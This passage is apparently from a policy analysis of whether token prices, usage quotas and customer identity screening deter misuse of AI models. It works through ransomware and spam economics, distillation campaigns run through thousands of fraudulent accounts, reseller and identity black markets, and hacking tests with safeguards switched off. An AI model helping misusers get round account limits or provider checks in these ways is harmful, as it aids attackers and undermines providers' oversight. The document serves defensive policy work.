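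The calculation also leaves out every other cost of the attack. A crew of this kind usually rents its ransomware from a larger group, which takes about 20% of each ransom. Murray and colleagues also cite an estimate of $100,000 a month for salaries, servers and tools, though they doubt how well it fits a crew of this size. Subtracting both would leave about $2,450 per attempt, or 29 times the cost of the run. Becker's model would also count the risk of prison as a cost. But a crew that used a model for much of its work could manage with fewer people.

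The size of the ransom matters more than any of these adjustments. Affiliates of LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, received an average of about $30,000 per payment in 2024, after police had disrupted it. If 6.4% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay, the break-even price is $576, about seven times the cost of an Opus run. That income could not support ten people, but it might support one or two who relied on AI for most of the work. Price would deter small newcomers like these more than an established crew. LockBit at one time asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, worth tens of thousands of dollars, so anyone who joined on those terms could afford many $85 runs.

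### Leaving the model or shortening the attack

The crew would give up the attack altogether at the break-even price, but it would abandon a particular model at a much lower price. If a hosted model succeeds in 6.4% of attempts and an open-weight model that costs $46 a run succeeds in 5.4%, the extra percentage point is worth $1,650 per attempt. The crew would therefore switch once the hosted model cost more than about $1,700 a run, which is 20 times the Opus price. The switch would prevent only one in six successful attacks.

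A higher price could also lead an attacker to buy fewer tokens per attempt. The effect depends on whether the attacker is short of money. In AISI's example, a model with a limit of 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time, and an average run at that limit costs about $10. If prices rose tenfold, an amateur with only $10 to spend could afford 5 million tokens, and the success rate would fall to about 12%. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that tests at low budgets help show what misusers with few resources could do, while tests at high budgets help show what well-resourced ones could do.

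The ransomware crew would not economise in this way. If doubling the length of an $85 run raised the chance of success by only half a percentage point, the extra length would be worth $825 to the crew, which would still gain by paying for it if prices rose ninefold.

In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% of the puzzles with a limit of $0.80 per puzzle, at an average cost of $1.03 per puzzle solved, including spending on failed attempts. Raising the limit to $2.10 increased its success rate to 86%, but each additional puzzle solved cost about $4.60. An attacker with thousands of possible victims can likewise set a low limit and give up on the difficult ones, so a price rise would mainly protect targets that were already hard to break into.

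### Which kinds of misuse respond to price?

The ratio of the break-even price to the current cost shows how far the price of a model would have to rise before a type of misuse stopped being profitable. The spam figures come from the example in the first section. The low-ransom case uses the average ransom paid to LockBit in 2024.

| Misuse | Break-even price per attempt | Model cost per attempt | Ratio |
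|---|---|---|---|
| Spam message written by GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 cent | 0.8 cents | 1.25 |
| The same message written by GPT-6.2 Sol | 1 cent | 0.2 cents | 5 |
| Ransomware, low ransoms | $576 | $85 | 7 |
| Ransomware, Murray and colleagues' estimates | $10,560 | $85 | 124 |

High-volume, low-value abuse such as spam is the most sensitive to price, because each attempt earns almost nothing. But spammers can also switch most easily to a cheaper model, so raising the price of Astra alone would do little to reduce spam.

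Rare, high-value attacks need more skill, and a frontier model is harder to replace in them, but their profits also far exceed the cost of using the model. Murray and colleagues put the price of a ready-made exploit at roughly $10,000 to $50,000, depending on how new and reliable it is. Crosley describes a test in which a researcher at Anthropic had an open-weight model turn the public details of a software fix into a working exploit. The model ran for eight hours and cost $20.40, and the researcher spent 20 minutes on the task. Selling one exploit for $10,000 would pay for about 490 such runs.

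Breunig argued that the market value of an exploit determines how much attackers will spend, so they buy more tokens when tokens get cheaper. Exploits should lose value as they become easier to make, which limits this effect. To deter attackers, a provider would still have to adjust its prices to match the value of a successful attack.

Misusers who are not after money, such as a state agency or a group seeking a biological weapon, have no break-even price. The price of long runs might deter a hobbyist who breaks into systems out of curiosity, but the price of a $1.73 task would not. List prices also overstate what some misusers pay, because unauthorised resellers offer hosted access at a discount.

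In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, refusals blocked attempts that price would not have deterred. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the Cybench puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. Sol solved few puzzles, but its cost per success was the lowest of any model, at $0.42, because a refused attempt ends early and costs almost nothing. An attack can therefore look cheap on a model whose safeguards prevent it. The AISI and CAISI tests, by contrast, measured what hosted models could do with some of their safeguards switched off, so a member of the public could not necessarily have bought the same results for the same money.

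### Would a higher price help defenders?

Breunig concluded more broadly from AISI's results that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, the owner of a system must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them to make it safe. He compared this to cryptocurrency mining, where success depends on the amount of computing done. On this view, a general price rise favours neither side, since a dollar buys fewer tokens for both. But it would hurt defenders with little money, such as volunteers who maintain free software, more than a gang that expects a large ransom.

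At current prices, many defenders can afford to use AI models to search their systems for weaknesses. AISI used several frontier models to search its own research platform, and one of them found a five-step way in. That search cost less than £150 in tokens, according to Crosley. The larger expense was the time experienced engineers spent picking out the serious reports. Defenders can also share the cost when many companies depend on the same open-source software, as Breunig pointed out, although widely used software is also a more valuable target.

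The programmer antirez rejected the comparison with mining. He tried weaker models on a known flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and found that they guessed at familiar types of bug without identifying how two separate mistakes combined to cause the problem. In his view, "better models, and faster access to such models, will win". GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 supports his view, while the steady progress of the strongest models fits Breunig's account. Both can be right if extra spending helps only once a model is good enough for the task. In that case, giving defenders early access to a capable model would help them more than raising its price for everyone.

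### How long does a new capability stay expensive?

The best argument for price applies to new abilities. At first, a model may manage a difficult attack only by using a huge number of tokens, when those tokens are also most expensive. If an attempt cost $100,000, Murray and colleagues' ransomware crew would lose money on it, and defenders would have some time to prepare. The provider would not need to add a surcharge, because the cost of running the model would keep most misusers out.

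Recent model releases suggest that this period lasts months. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later with similar ability on short hacking tasks, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later with similar ability on such tasks, cost $0.28. The price of a given ability therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 in four months in the first comparison and about 45 in five months in the second. If costs kept falling at those rates, a $100,000 attempt would drop below the crew's break-even price of $10,560 after about ten months at the slower rate and three months at the faster one.

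Newer models also do more with the same number of tokens. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could complete with 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With that budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Seven months later, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more. 2.5 million tokens cost about $2 at the average cost per token of the Opus runs, and less than $11 at five times that rate.

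The comparisons of cost per task cover only two pairs of models, and only tasks easy enough for both models in a pair to solve every time. Harder attacks could stay expensive for longer. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack about three months after Mythos Preview first did, but it succeeded in only 1 of 10 attempts, so an attacker using it would have needed about ten runs per success. While an ability is still that unreliable or costly, the misusers most likely to pay for it are the best funded, especially states.

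## What do usage quotas prevent?

A fixed cap is suited to harm that rises steeply with use, but providers apply caps per account, and one misuser may hold many accounts. Whether a quota prevents a particular misuse therefore depends on how much use the task requires and how much another account costs.

### The limits providers set

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a customer can use per minute, and a spending limit caps the monthly bill. Flat-fee subscriptions usually have an allowance that refills after a few hours, a week or a month.

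Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the caps for each tier of API customer. The company assigns tiers automatically, based on an organisation's usage history and account standing. The table shows the limits for Claude Fable 5.2 in late November 2026. The last column assumes prices of $8 per million fresh input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Time to reach the spending cap at full speed |
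|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | About 1 hour |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 million | 300,000 | About 40 minutes |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4 million | 800,000 | About 52 hours |

Over a month, the spending cap is much tighter than the rate limit. Cached input does not count towards the per-minute input limit, so a customer who draws 80% of its input from the cache can process five times as much input per minute, but it is still billed for the cached input. New organisations may start on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, and the largest customers negotiate their own limits.

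At OpenAI, a customer's usage tier depends on how much credit they have bought in total. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, customers who have bought $5 of credit can use up to $500 worth a month, those who have bought $100 can use $5,000, and those who have bought $500 can use $200,000. This is a weak test of trustworthiness, because a misuser who needs the tokens anyway loses nothing by buying $500 worth to qualify for the $200,000 limit.

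### Capacity, billing or misuse?

Most of these limits would exist even if nobody misused the models. OpenAI says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API to disrupt the service, which harms OpenAI and its customers more than outsiders. Anthropic says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, reduce accidental overspending and distribute resources fairly. It links one limit, the lower starting allowance for new accounts, specifically to fraud and abuse.

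OpenAI's advice to businesses that build products on its models comes closer to a misuse control. OpenAI recommends that they set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, and either block or manually review anyone who exceeds it. Manual review lets a business keep the limit low without blocking honest heavy users.

The limits have also risen as models have become more capable. In September 2025, OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit on its entry paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). The equivalent tier now allows a million on the Astra models. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute in May 2026, according to Ansari. In November, the Start tier allowed 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute for Fable 5.2. These increases make more sense if computing capacity sets the limits.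 If misuse were the main reason for them, one would expect them to tighten as models became more dangerous.

NVIDIA's safety framework does treat quotas as a safety measure. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, list request caps and time-based quotas among ways to slow the onset of a hazard. They score a hazard as

frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

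with a maximum of 64. If a quota turned the worst possible hazard from instantaneous (2 points) to gradual (0.5 points), the score would fall from 64 to 40. The frequency score would not change, because on this view a quota makes misuse slower but no less likely. Ansari is similarly cautious. Of the six combinations of misuser type and skill to which rate limiting applies, he rates it adequate against two and only partly effective against four.

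### One person, many accounts

A misuser's total allowance is the quota multiplied by the number of accounts they hold. The quota is therefore only an inconvenience if accounts are free and easy to open, though it works like a price increase if each account costs money.

Let *p* be the list price per million tokens, *a* the cost of an account, and *T* the number of tokens, in millions, that a misuser gets from the account before reaching its limit or losing it. Then

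effective price = *p* + *a* / *T*

If an account costs $30 and yields 100 million tokens, it adds $0.30 per million tokens. A 100-million-token run like those in AISI's network test would then cost $115 instead of $85. The table shows how the cost of that run rises if each account yields fewer tokens.

| Tokens per account | Added price per million tokens | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $0.30 | $115 |
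| 10 million | $3 | $385 |
| 1 million | $30 | $3,085 |
| 250,000 | $120 | $12,085 |

An attacker who earns only small ransoms, with a break-even price of $576, would give up between the second and third rows. The established ransomware crew, with a break-even price of $10,560, would continue until each account yielded less than about 290,000 tokens. The spammer has a much smaller profit margin. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the spam in the first section costs $40 per million tokens and earns $50, so $30 accounts would eliminate the profit if each yielded fewer than 3 million tokens, or about 15,000 messages.

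A provider can reduce *T* by tightening the quota, which restricts everyone, or by closing abusive accounts sooner, which mainly restricts misusers. An honest customer who uses 100 million tokens a month for two years spreads the same $30 over 2.4 billion tokens, or about one cent per million. Without closures, a monthly quota adds almost nothing to a patient misuser's costs, because the allowance renews and the misuser can keep using the same account indefinitely.

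The provider can also raise *a*, for instance by checking customers' identities. Money that buys tokens doesn't count towards *a*, so OpenAI's $500 threshold adds nothing to it unless the account closes before the customer has used the credit. With free accounts, *p* is zero and *a* may be little more than the trouble of signing up. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to 64 AI services, 93% of them new in 2026.

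### The distillation campaigns

The best public evidence of how misusers respond to account limits comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on a stronger model's (the teacher's) answers to prompts. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. When a competitor does it without permission, the immediate harm is commercial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that it also endangers the public, because the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a business interest here, but the argument is plausible, since the student's developer decides which safeguards to add.

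Distillation takes many queries because each answer teaches the student model very little, and the student has to see a wide range of tasks. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "query budget" for the number of calls a distiller can make, which depends on money, on the provider's quotas and monitoring, and on the distiller's ability to get round them. Distillers are also limited by the supply of good prompts, which are expensive to produce in large numbers.

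In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The overall average was about 670 exchanges per account, but Moonshot had only hundreds of accounts, so its average must have been more than 3,400.

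An average of 670 requests per account is far too low for request limits to have mattered much. Even at 50 requests a minute, the lowest-tier limit that Ansari recorded three months later, an account could have sent that many in under 14 minutes. The companies had other reasons to spread their use across accounts, since Anthropic was closing accounts and a busy one attracts attention. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) explains that copying a model quickly through a single account takes a conspicuously high rate of queries, whereas hundreds of accounts can each behave like an ordinary user. A strict quota may therefore push someone misusing a model on a large scale to spread requests across many accounts, which is harder to detect.

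The effective-price formula gives a rough estimate of what the accounts cost. At an assumed $30 each, 24,000 accounts come to $720,000, or 4.5 cents per exchange. If an exchange used 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens at the Opus prices of $5 and $25 per million, the tokens cost another 3 cents. The accounts would then have more than doubled the price of copying Claude, but the total would still have been about $1.2 million, which a company developing frontier models can afford. The true figure was probably lower, because distillers shared accounts with other users. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Distillers also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale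 Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts with one another. A single distillation query looks like a legitimate one, as *DistillGuard* (2026) observes, but Anthropic saw variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. The companies needed so many queries that their campaigns could be detected, even though no single account had to send many. Closing accounts did not end the problem, because new ones replaced them.

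Anthropic had already tightened verification for the types of account that distillers most often exploited by the time of the February report, but the next campaign was larger. Operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab held nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The campaign lasted from 22 April to 5 June, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported. The accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, 70% more than in the earlier campaigns, so there is no sign that Anthropic's measures had reduced the number of exchanges distillers got from each account. Over 45 days, that average is only about 26 exchanges per account a day. A daily cap low enough to interfere with that would also stop many ordinary programmers partway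 through the working day.

Later reports suggest that distillation continued to grow. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) mentions a single Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the only misuse case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models was distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that OpenAI disrupted and traced back to early July.

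### Tasks that need volume and tasks that need a few answers

The amount of use a misuser needs ranges from very many requests for distillation to very few for help with one difficult step in making a weapon. The table compares four tasks under a hypothetical cap of 100 requests a day, using round numbers for the first three and the February total for the fourth.

| Task | Requests needed | Time with one account | Accounts needed to finish in 30 days |
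|---|---|---|---|
| Help with one step of a weapon | 20 | Less than a day | 1 |
| An attack that takes 1,000 attempts | 1,000 | 10 days | 1 |
| Bulk spam | 1 million | 27 years | 334 |
| Distillation on the scale of February's campaigns | 16 million | 438 years | 5,334 |

The cap makes the last two tasks impossible for anyone who cannot obtain hundreds or thousands of accounts. It delays the attack by ten days and has no effect on the search for a biological weapon. Real quotas are also far looser than 100 requests a day. With a single account on Anthropic's Start tier, the small group in the first section could use all 10 million tokens for its weapon search in 50 minutes at full speed. This would cost $240 of its $500 monthly allowance.

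The ransomware crew's usage is closer to the weapon-maker's than to the distiller's. Its 200 runs a year at $85 each come to about $1,400 a month, which would fit within the spending caps of three Start accounts or a single Scale account. A software firm with a few programmers might easily spend as much.

Quotas can help prevent misuse that needs only a few answers if safeguards make those answers hard to get. Suppose a filter wrongly lets through one harmful request in 1,000, and the provider closes an account after 20 blocked requests. One account then gives a misuser about a 2% chance of success. A 50% chance takes about 690 attempts, which would require 35 accounts and about $1,050 at $30 per account. That might discourage a curious amateur, though not a determined group. A limit on blocked requests also restricts ordinary customers much less than a limit on all requests, because few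 of them trigger the filter often. Biologists and security researchers do, so they would need a way to appeal.

### Stolen accounts and time to respond

Quotas are most dependable when the misuser has only one account and cannot easily get another like it, as when a thief steals a customer's credentials. On the Start tier, a thief running Fable 5.2 at full speed would use $8 of tokens a minute, or about $11,500 a day, but the spending cap stops this at $500. Larger customers have much less protection, since a thief could run a Scale account at full speed for two days before reaching $200,000. Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers set a lower limit, which causes little disruption if normal use is well below it. On OpenAI's platform, the customer has to choose a hard limit to stop the traffic, because a spending alert only sends a notification.

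Heavy traffic also takes time to build up. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, it takes more than two hours to reach the 40 million a minute that the top standard tier allows. OpenAI designed this limit to protect its servers, but the gradual increase also gives the owner of a stolen account some time to notice.

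Against a misuser with many accounts, what matters is how quickly the provider finds them. The most that a campaign can extract is

quota per day × number of accounts × days before closure

so a lower quota and faster detection reinforce each other. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. Had Anthropic shut down all of its accounts after 10 days and kept replacements out, the operators would have got about 6.4 million exchanges instead of 29 million.

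## How does customer screening work, and how many misusers can it catch?

As the distillation campaigns showed, closing an account does little if the misuser can easily open another. Providers have begun to ask some customers for information beyond a phone number and a payment card, such as a passport, a company registration number or a statement of what they plan to do. These checks can expose a false name or a company whose owner is barred, but they do not show what a customer intends. Because misusers are rare, even a fairly accurate screen flags far more innocent customers than misusers.

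### From passport to continuing review

A full check starts with an identity document and a live photo. OpenAI and Anthropic both require the original physical document, refuse scans, screenshots and digital IDs, and may also ask for a selfie, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. If the selfie matches the document, the person pictured probably took part in the check, but someone else could use the account afterwards. The match may also not be genuine. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a black market in identities, some forged and some belonging to real people.

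If the customer is a business, the provider also checks that it exists. Anthropic asks for the business's legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI may compare the details with official business or tax records and ask for evidence that the applicant can act for the company. These checks can catch an invented company or someone who falsely claims to represent a real one. A shell company, which has a valid registration but does no real business, would pass them.

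The next step is to find out who owns the company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner as anyone who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. Anthropic applies a different test. Since September 2025 it has barred firms that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions it does not serve, such as China. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company is barred wherever it operates, while one with a 45% Chinese stake passes this test. Qian notes that the rule closed a gap that had let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms keep their access. The rule still depends on accurate ownership records.

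The provider can then compare the names of the company, its owners and its managers with government lists. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) recommends checking customers of biological models against three US lists: the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and firms, the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations and the Commerce Department's Entity List. It also recommends refusing anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. With these criteria, staff don't have to judge who seems trustworthy. A confirmed match is a clear reason to refuse service, but most people who have never been caught are not on any list.

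OpenAI also asks organisations about their activities or intended use. Egan and Heim note that a cloud company can easily collect such statements but may struggle to verify them, partly because some cloud services prevent it from seeing customers' data. The provider of a hosted model can usually check them more easily, by comparing them with the user's requests. In Feldman and colleagues' example, a request for sequences that resemble viral proteins makes sense from a researcher developing an influenza vaccine, but would prompt a closer look if the user claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes.

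The provider continues that comparison for as long as the customer uses the service. It can also repeat the earlier checks if a company changes owners or its use goes beyond the project it described.

None of these steps establishes intent. A biologist with a genuine passport, a university post, a clean record and a plausible project would pass every check at sign-up, even if they planned to make a weapon. Review during use would catch them only if their requests revealed the plan.

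### Who has to show a passport?

OpenAI introduced its organisation check in April 2025 as a condition for using some advanced models. At first, each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), so one person could have verified about four in a year. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested that OpenAI wanted to block malicious developers and tie each developer to a single client.

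The check applies only to certain products, features and models. A customer who fails it keeps whatever access they already had, so failure shuts a misuser out of the newest abilities but leaves the account open. OpenAI also asks some users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for the service at all, and allows no exceptions, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

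Anthropic began checking some Claude users' IDs in April 2026. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to check identity this thoroughly. Anthropic may ask for ID when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, or during what it calls routine platform integrity checks. In June, a spokesperson said the policy affected a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). By August, Anthropic's help page also covered checks on businesses.

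Some refusals may have little to do with misuse. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that in October, holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they had lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, Anthropic was using the checks to enforce a rule about whom it serves, and the number of accounts closed does not measure how many misusers it found.

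### Why most flagged customers are innocent

Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are misusers. Its screen catches 80% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 80 misusers and 9,999 legitimate customers, so only one flagged customer in 126 is a misuser. The other 20 misusers get through.

This is known as the base-rate problem. Let *b* be the fraction of customers who are misusers, *r* the fraction of misusers that the screen catches, and *f* the fraction of legitimate customers that it wrongly flags. Then

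misusers' share of flagged customers = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When the share of customers who are misusers (*b*) is tiny, the share of flagged customers who are misusers depends mostly on the false-positive rate (*f*). A screen that caught all 100 misusers would still flag the same 9,999 legitimate customers. For half of the flagged customers to be misusers, a screen that catches 80% of misusers could wrongly flag only about one in 12,500 legitimate customers.

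If the provider refused everyone flagged, it would turn away about 125 legitimate customers for each misuser. If staff instead spent half an hour reviewing each case, the work would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly a year for three people. A large AI company could afford that for a million customers. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. With 100 million customers, the same screen would wrongly flag about a million.

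Identity checks alone would probably catch fewer than 80% of misusers. A misuser with a genuine document and no record passes, and one who buys from an unauthorised reseller never faces the check. If half of the 100 misusers used such resellers, a screen that caught 80% of the others would stop only 40.

### Screening only for dangerous capabilities

A provider can avoid most of these false alarms by checking only customers who ask for dangerous capabilities. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives the example of collecting identity information from users who seek certain biological capabilities, such as help developing novel pathogens.

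Suppose 5,000 of the million customers ask for capabilities of this kind, including 80 of the 100 misusers. The table compares screening everyone with screening only this group. The last row assumes that the screen mistakes more of the group's legitimate customers for misusers, since many of them would be biologists or security researchers whose work resembles misuse.

| Who is screened | Legitimate customers wrongly flagged | Misusers caught | Misusers not caught | Misusers' share of flags |
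|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 million customers | 9,999 (1%) | 80 | 20 | 0.8% |
| The 5,000 who ask | 49 (1%) | 64 | 36 | 57% |
| The 5,000 who ask, with more mistakes | 246 (5%) | 64 | 36 | 21% |

With a 1% error rate, staff could review all the flags in about 57 hours, and 995,000 customers would never have to show a document, but 16 more misusers would avoid detection. Of the 36 misusers not caught, 16 would pass the check and get the dangerous capability, while the other 20 would never ask for it and would remain under the ordinary safeguards.

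The narrow screen does better because misusers make up 1.6% of the people it checks, compared with 0.01% of all customers. But the provider has to recognise which requests are dangerous. If a filter classifies a harmful request as ordinary work, the provider never asks the customer for ID.

Monitoring can narrow the group in a similar way. Suppose monitoring flags the 10,079 customers in the first example, and the provider asks only them for ID. If the ID check stops half of the misusers and 1% of the legitimate customers, the provider turns away 40 misusers and about 100 legitimate customers. The other 40 misusers keep their access, but the provider now has a name for each of them.

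### What a verified name is good for

Screening can reduce misuse by excluding people, deterring those who fear losing their anonymity, making bans last, and giving investigators evidence. Only exclusion works without monitoring. The provider refuses a customer at sign-up because of a forged document, a barred owner or a name on a list. Exclusion is most useful against misusers who are already known.

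Loss of anonymity deters people only if they expect someone to notice what they do. Suppose monitoring detects 20% of serious offences, the provider can name 5% of the detected offenders without screening and 80% with it, and courts convict one in ten of those named. If the punishment is equivalent to $1 million, screening raises the expected punishment in Becker's model from $1,000 to $16,000 per offence. If monitoring detects only 1% of offences, the expected punishment with screening is $800. At either detection rate, the threat of punishment does little to deter a misuser whom no court can reach.

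A provider can ban a misuser only after detecting the misuse, and the ban lasts only if the provider recognises the person when they come back. Under OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person, someone who loses a verified account needs another person's identity to verify again, so the ban costs them roughly the price of an identity. As an indication of that price, Qian reports that iris scans collected for Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their eyes, sold on the black market for under $30. If a verified AI account were as cheap, screening would add no more to a misuser's costs than the $30 accounts assumed in the previous section.

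Bans are even less effective when the account belongs to a reseller. The provider sees the reseller's account but not its customers, and Qian reports that a new service can replace a banned one within hours. Most buyers appear to be students, developers and others who want cheap access or live where Anthropic does not sell, so using a reseller is weak evidence of harmful intent.

A banned customer can also move to a competitor. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest that providers of biological models share exclusion lists, so that a customer banned by one loses access to the others. Sharing lists would also make mistakes more harmful, because a wrongly banned researcher could not switch to another provider.

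Investigators need both a verified name and a record of what the customer did. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, holds the ID images, which Anthropic can consult and must disclose in response to valid legal demands. Anthropic also keeps 30 days of data for Fable. Without such records, police would know who opened an account but not what they did with it. If the customer's name was never verified, police might have a full record of an attack but only a stolen payment card to trace. Even a verified name can mislead them, and Qian warns that people whose faces end up in the identity market may face the legal consequences of what someone else did.

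### Checks at the cloud company

Egan and Heim propose screening earlier in the supply chain. Developers often train their models on computing power rented from cloud companies, which in 2023 were not required by US law to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim recommend that the government require checks on anyone whose use passes a threshold. They suggest starting at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million.

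Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they could see a customer approaching the threshold without looking at its code or data. They would then verify the customer and its owners, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. Warning signs would include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than current frontier models need. The cloud company could cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot recall exported chips.

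This would help to identify a sanctioned organisation training its own frontier model. It would do little about the misuse of existing models, and Egan and Heim exclude inference from their proposal. The $50 million would pay for nearly 600,000 of the $85 attack runs in AISI's tests, so a ransomware crew would never come near the threshold. Nor would someone renting a few chips to run an open-weight model reach it. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover huge numbers of ordinary customers, which would create the base-rate problem.

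Customers could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting a large project among several cloud companies. The companies could detect this by comparing records, but Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can share.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners (Miller & Chevalier, *Trade Compliance Flash*, 2024). They would also have to report dealings with foreigners that could lead to the training of large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The rule covers services that rent out servers, storage and networks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024), so a developer that only sells answers from its own model would probably fall outside it. The rule would not require identity checks on American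 customers.

### Institutions that vouch for scientists

Feldman and colleagues propose a scheme for specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins. They argue that checking the model's output is not enough, because software cannot yet reliably predict whether a new protein would be dangerous. Their scheme therefore combines three tiers of checks, which providers could introduce through their terms of service without a new law.

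In the first tier, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution. The institution confirms who the researcher is and what they plan to do, and the provider decides which institutions to trust. Standards would be stricter for more powerful models. A small protein model might be available through many institutions, while a model that can design whole genomes would be limited to institutions with proven oversight. An independent researcher would need an institution to sponsor them. Institutions that repeatedly vouch for people who misuse a model could lose access for all their staff.

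The second tier compares the model's output with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The provider can freeze a suspicious result while someone checks it against the researcher's stated purpose. The third tier looks for patterns over time, such as repeated warnings or use that does not fit the declared project. A person decides whether to suspend access.

The scheme eases the base-rate problem because few people need such models, and most who do already belong to an institution that knows them. Institutions can also judge a research plan better than an AI company's support staff can. But the provider relies on each institution to check carefully, and institutions have some reason to approve their own researchers. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a state could set up a front institution and that a patient insider could be hard to detect.

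Institutional endorsement would be harder to apply to general-purpose models. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for someone outside cutting-edge biology to use a tool that could design a pandemic agent, but they accept that the public has many legitimate uses for a general-purpose language model. The small group described in the first section might need only a chatbot's advice on a laboratory problem, and universities don't vouch for people who use chatbots. A provider of a general-purpose model could ask for an endorsement only when a customer wants the riskiest biological help.

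### Does the law require screening?

The US federal measures that come closest to a general screening duty are still proposals. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists the 2024 rule as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The rule was meant to implement two executive orders, one of which the government repealed in January 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026).

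The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to export-controlled technology (Crowell & Moring, 2026). It was still going through Congress on 30 July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). The bill is mainly about foreign access to advanced chips, and would not itself require AI companies to identify their users.

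In the European Union, providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) does not list customer identification among these duties. It also describes customer verification by cloud and computing providers as inconsistent.

Other laws can make screening necessary without specifying how to do it. US sanctions law, for example, forbids American companies from serving people and firms on the Treasury's list, so a provider has good reason to check customers' names against it.

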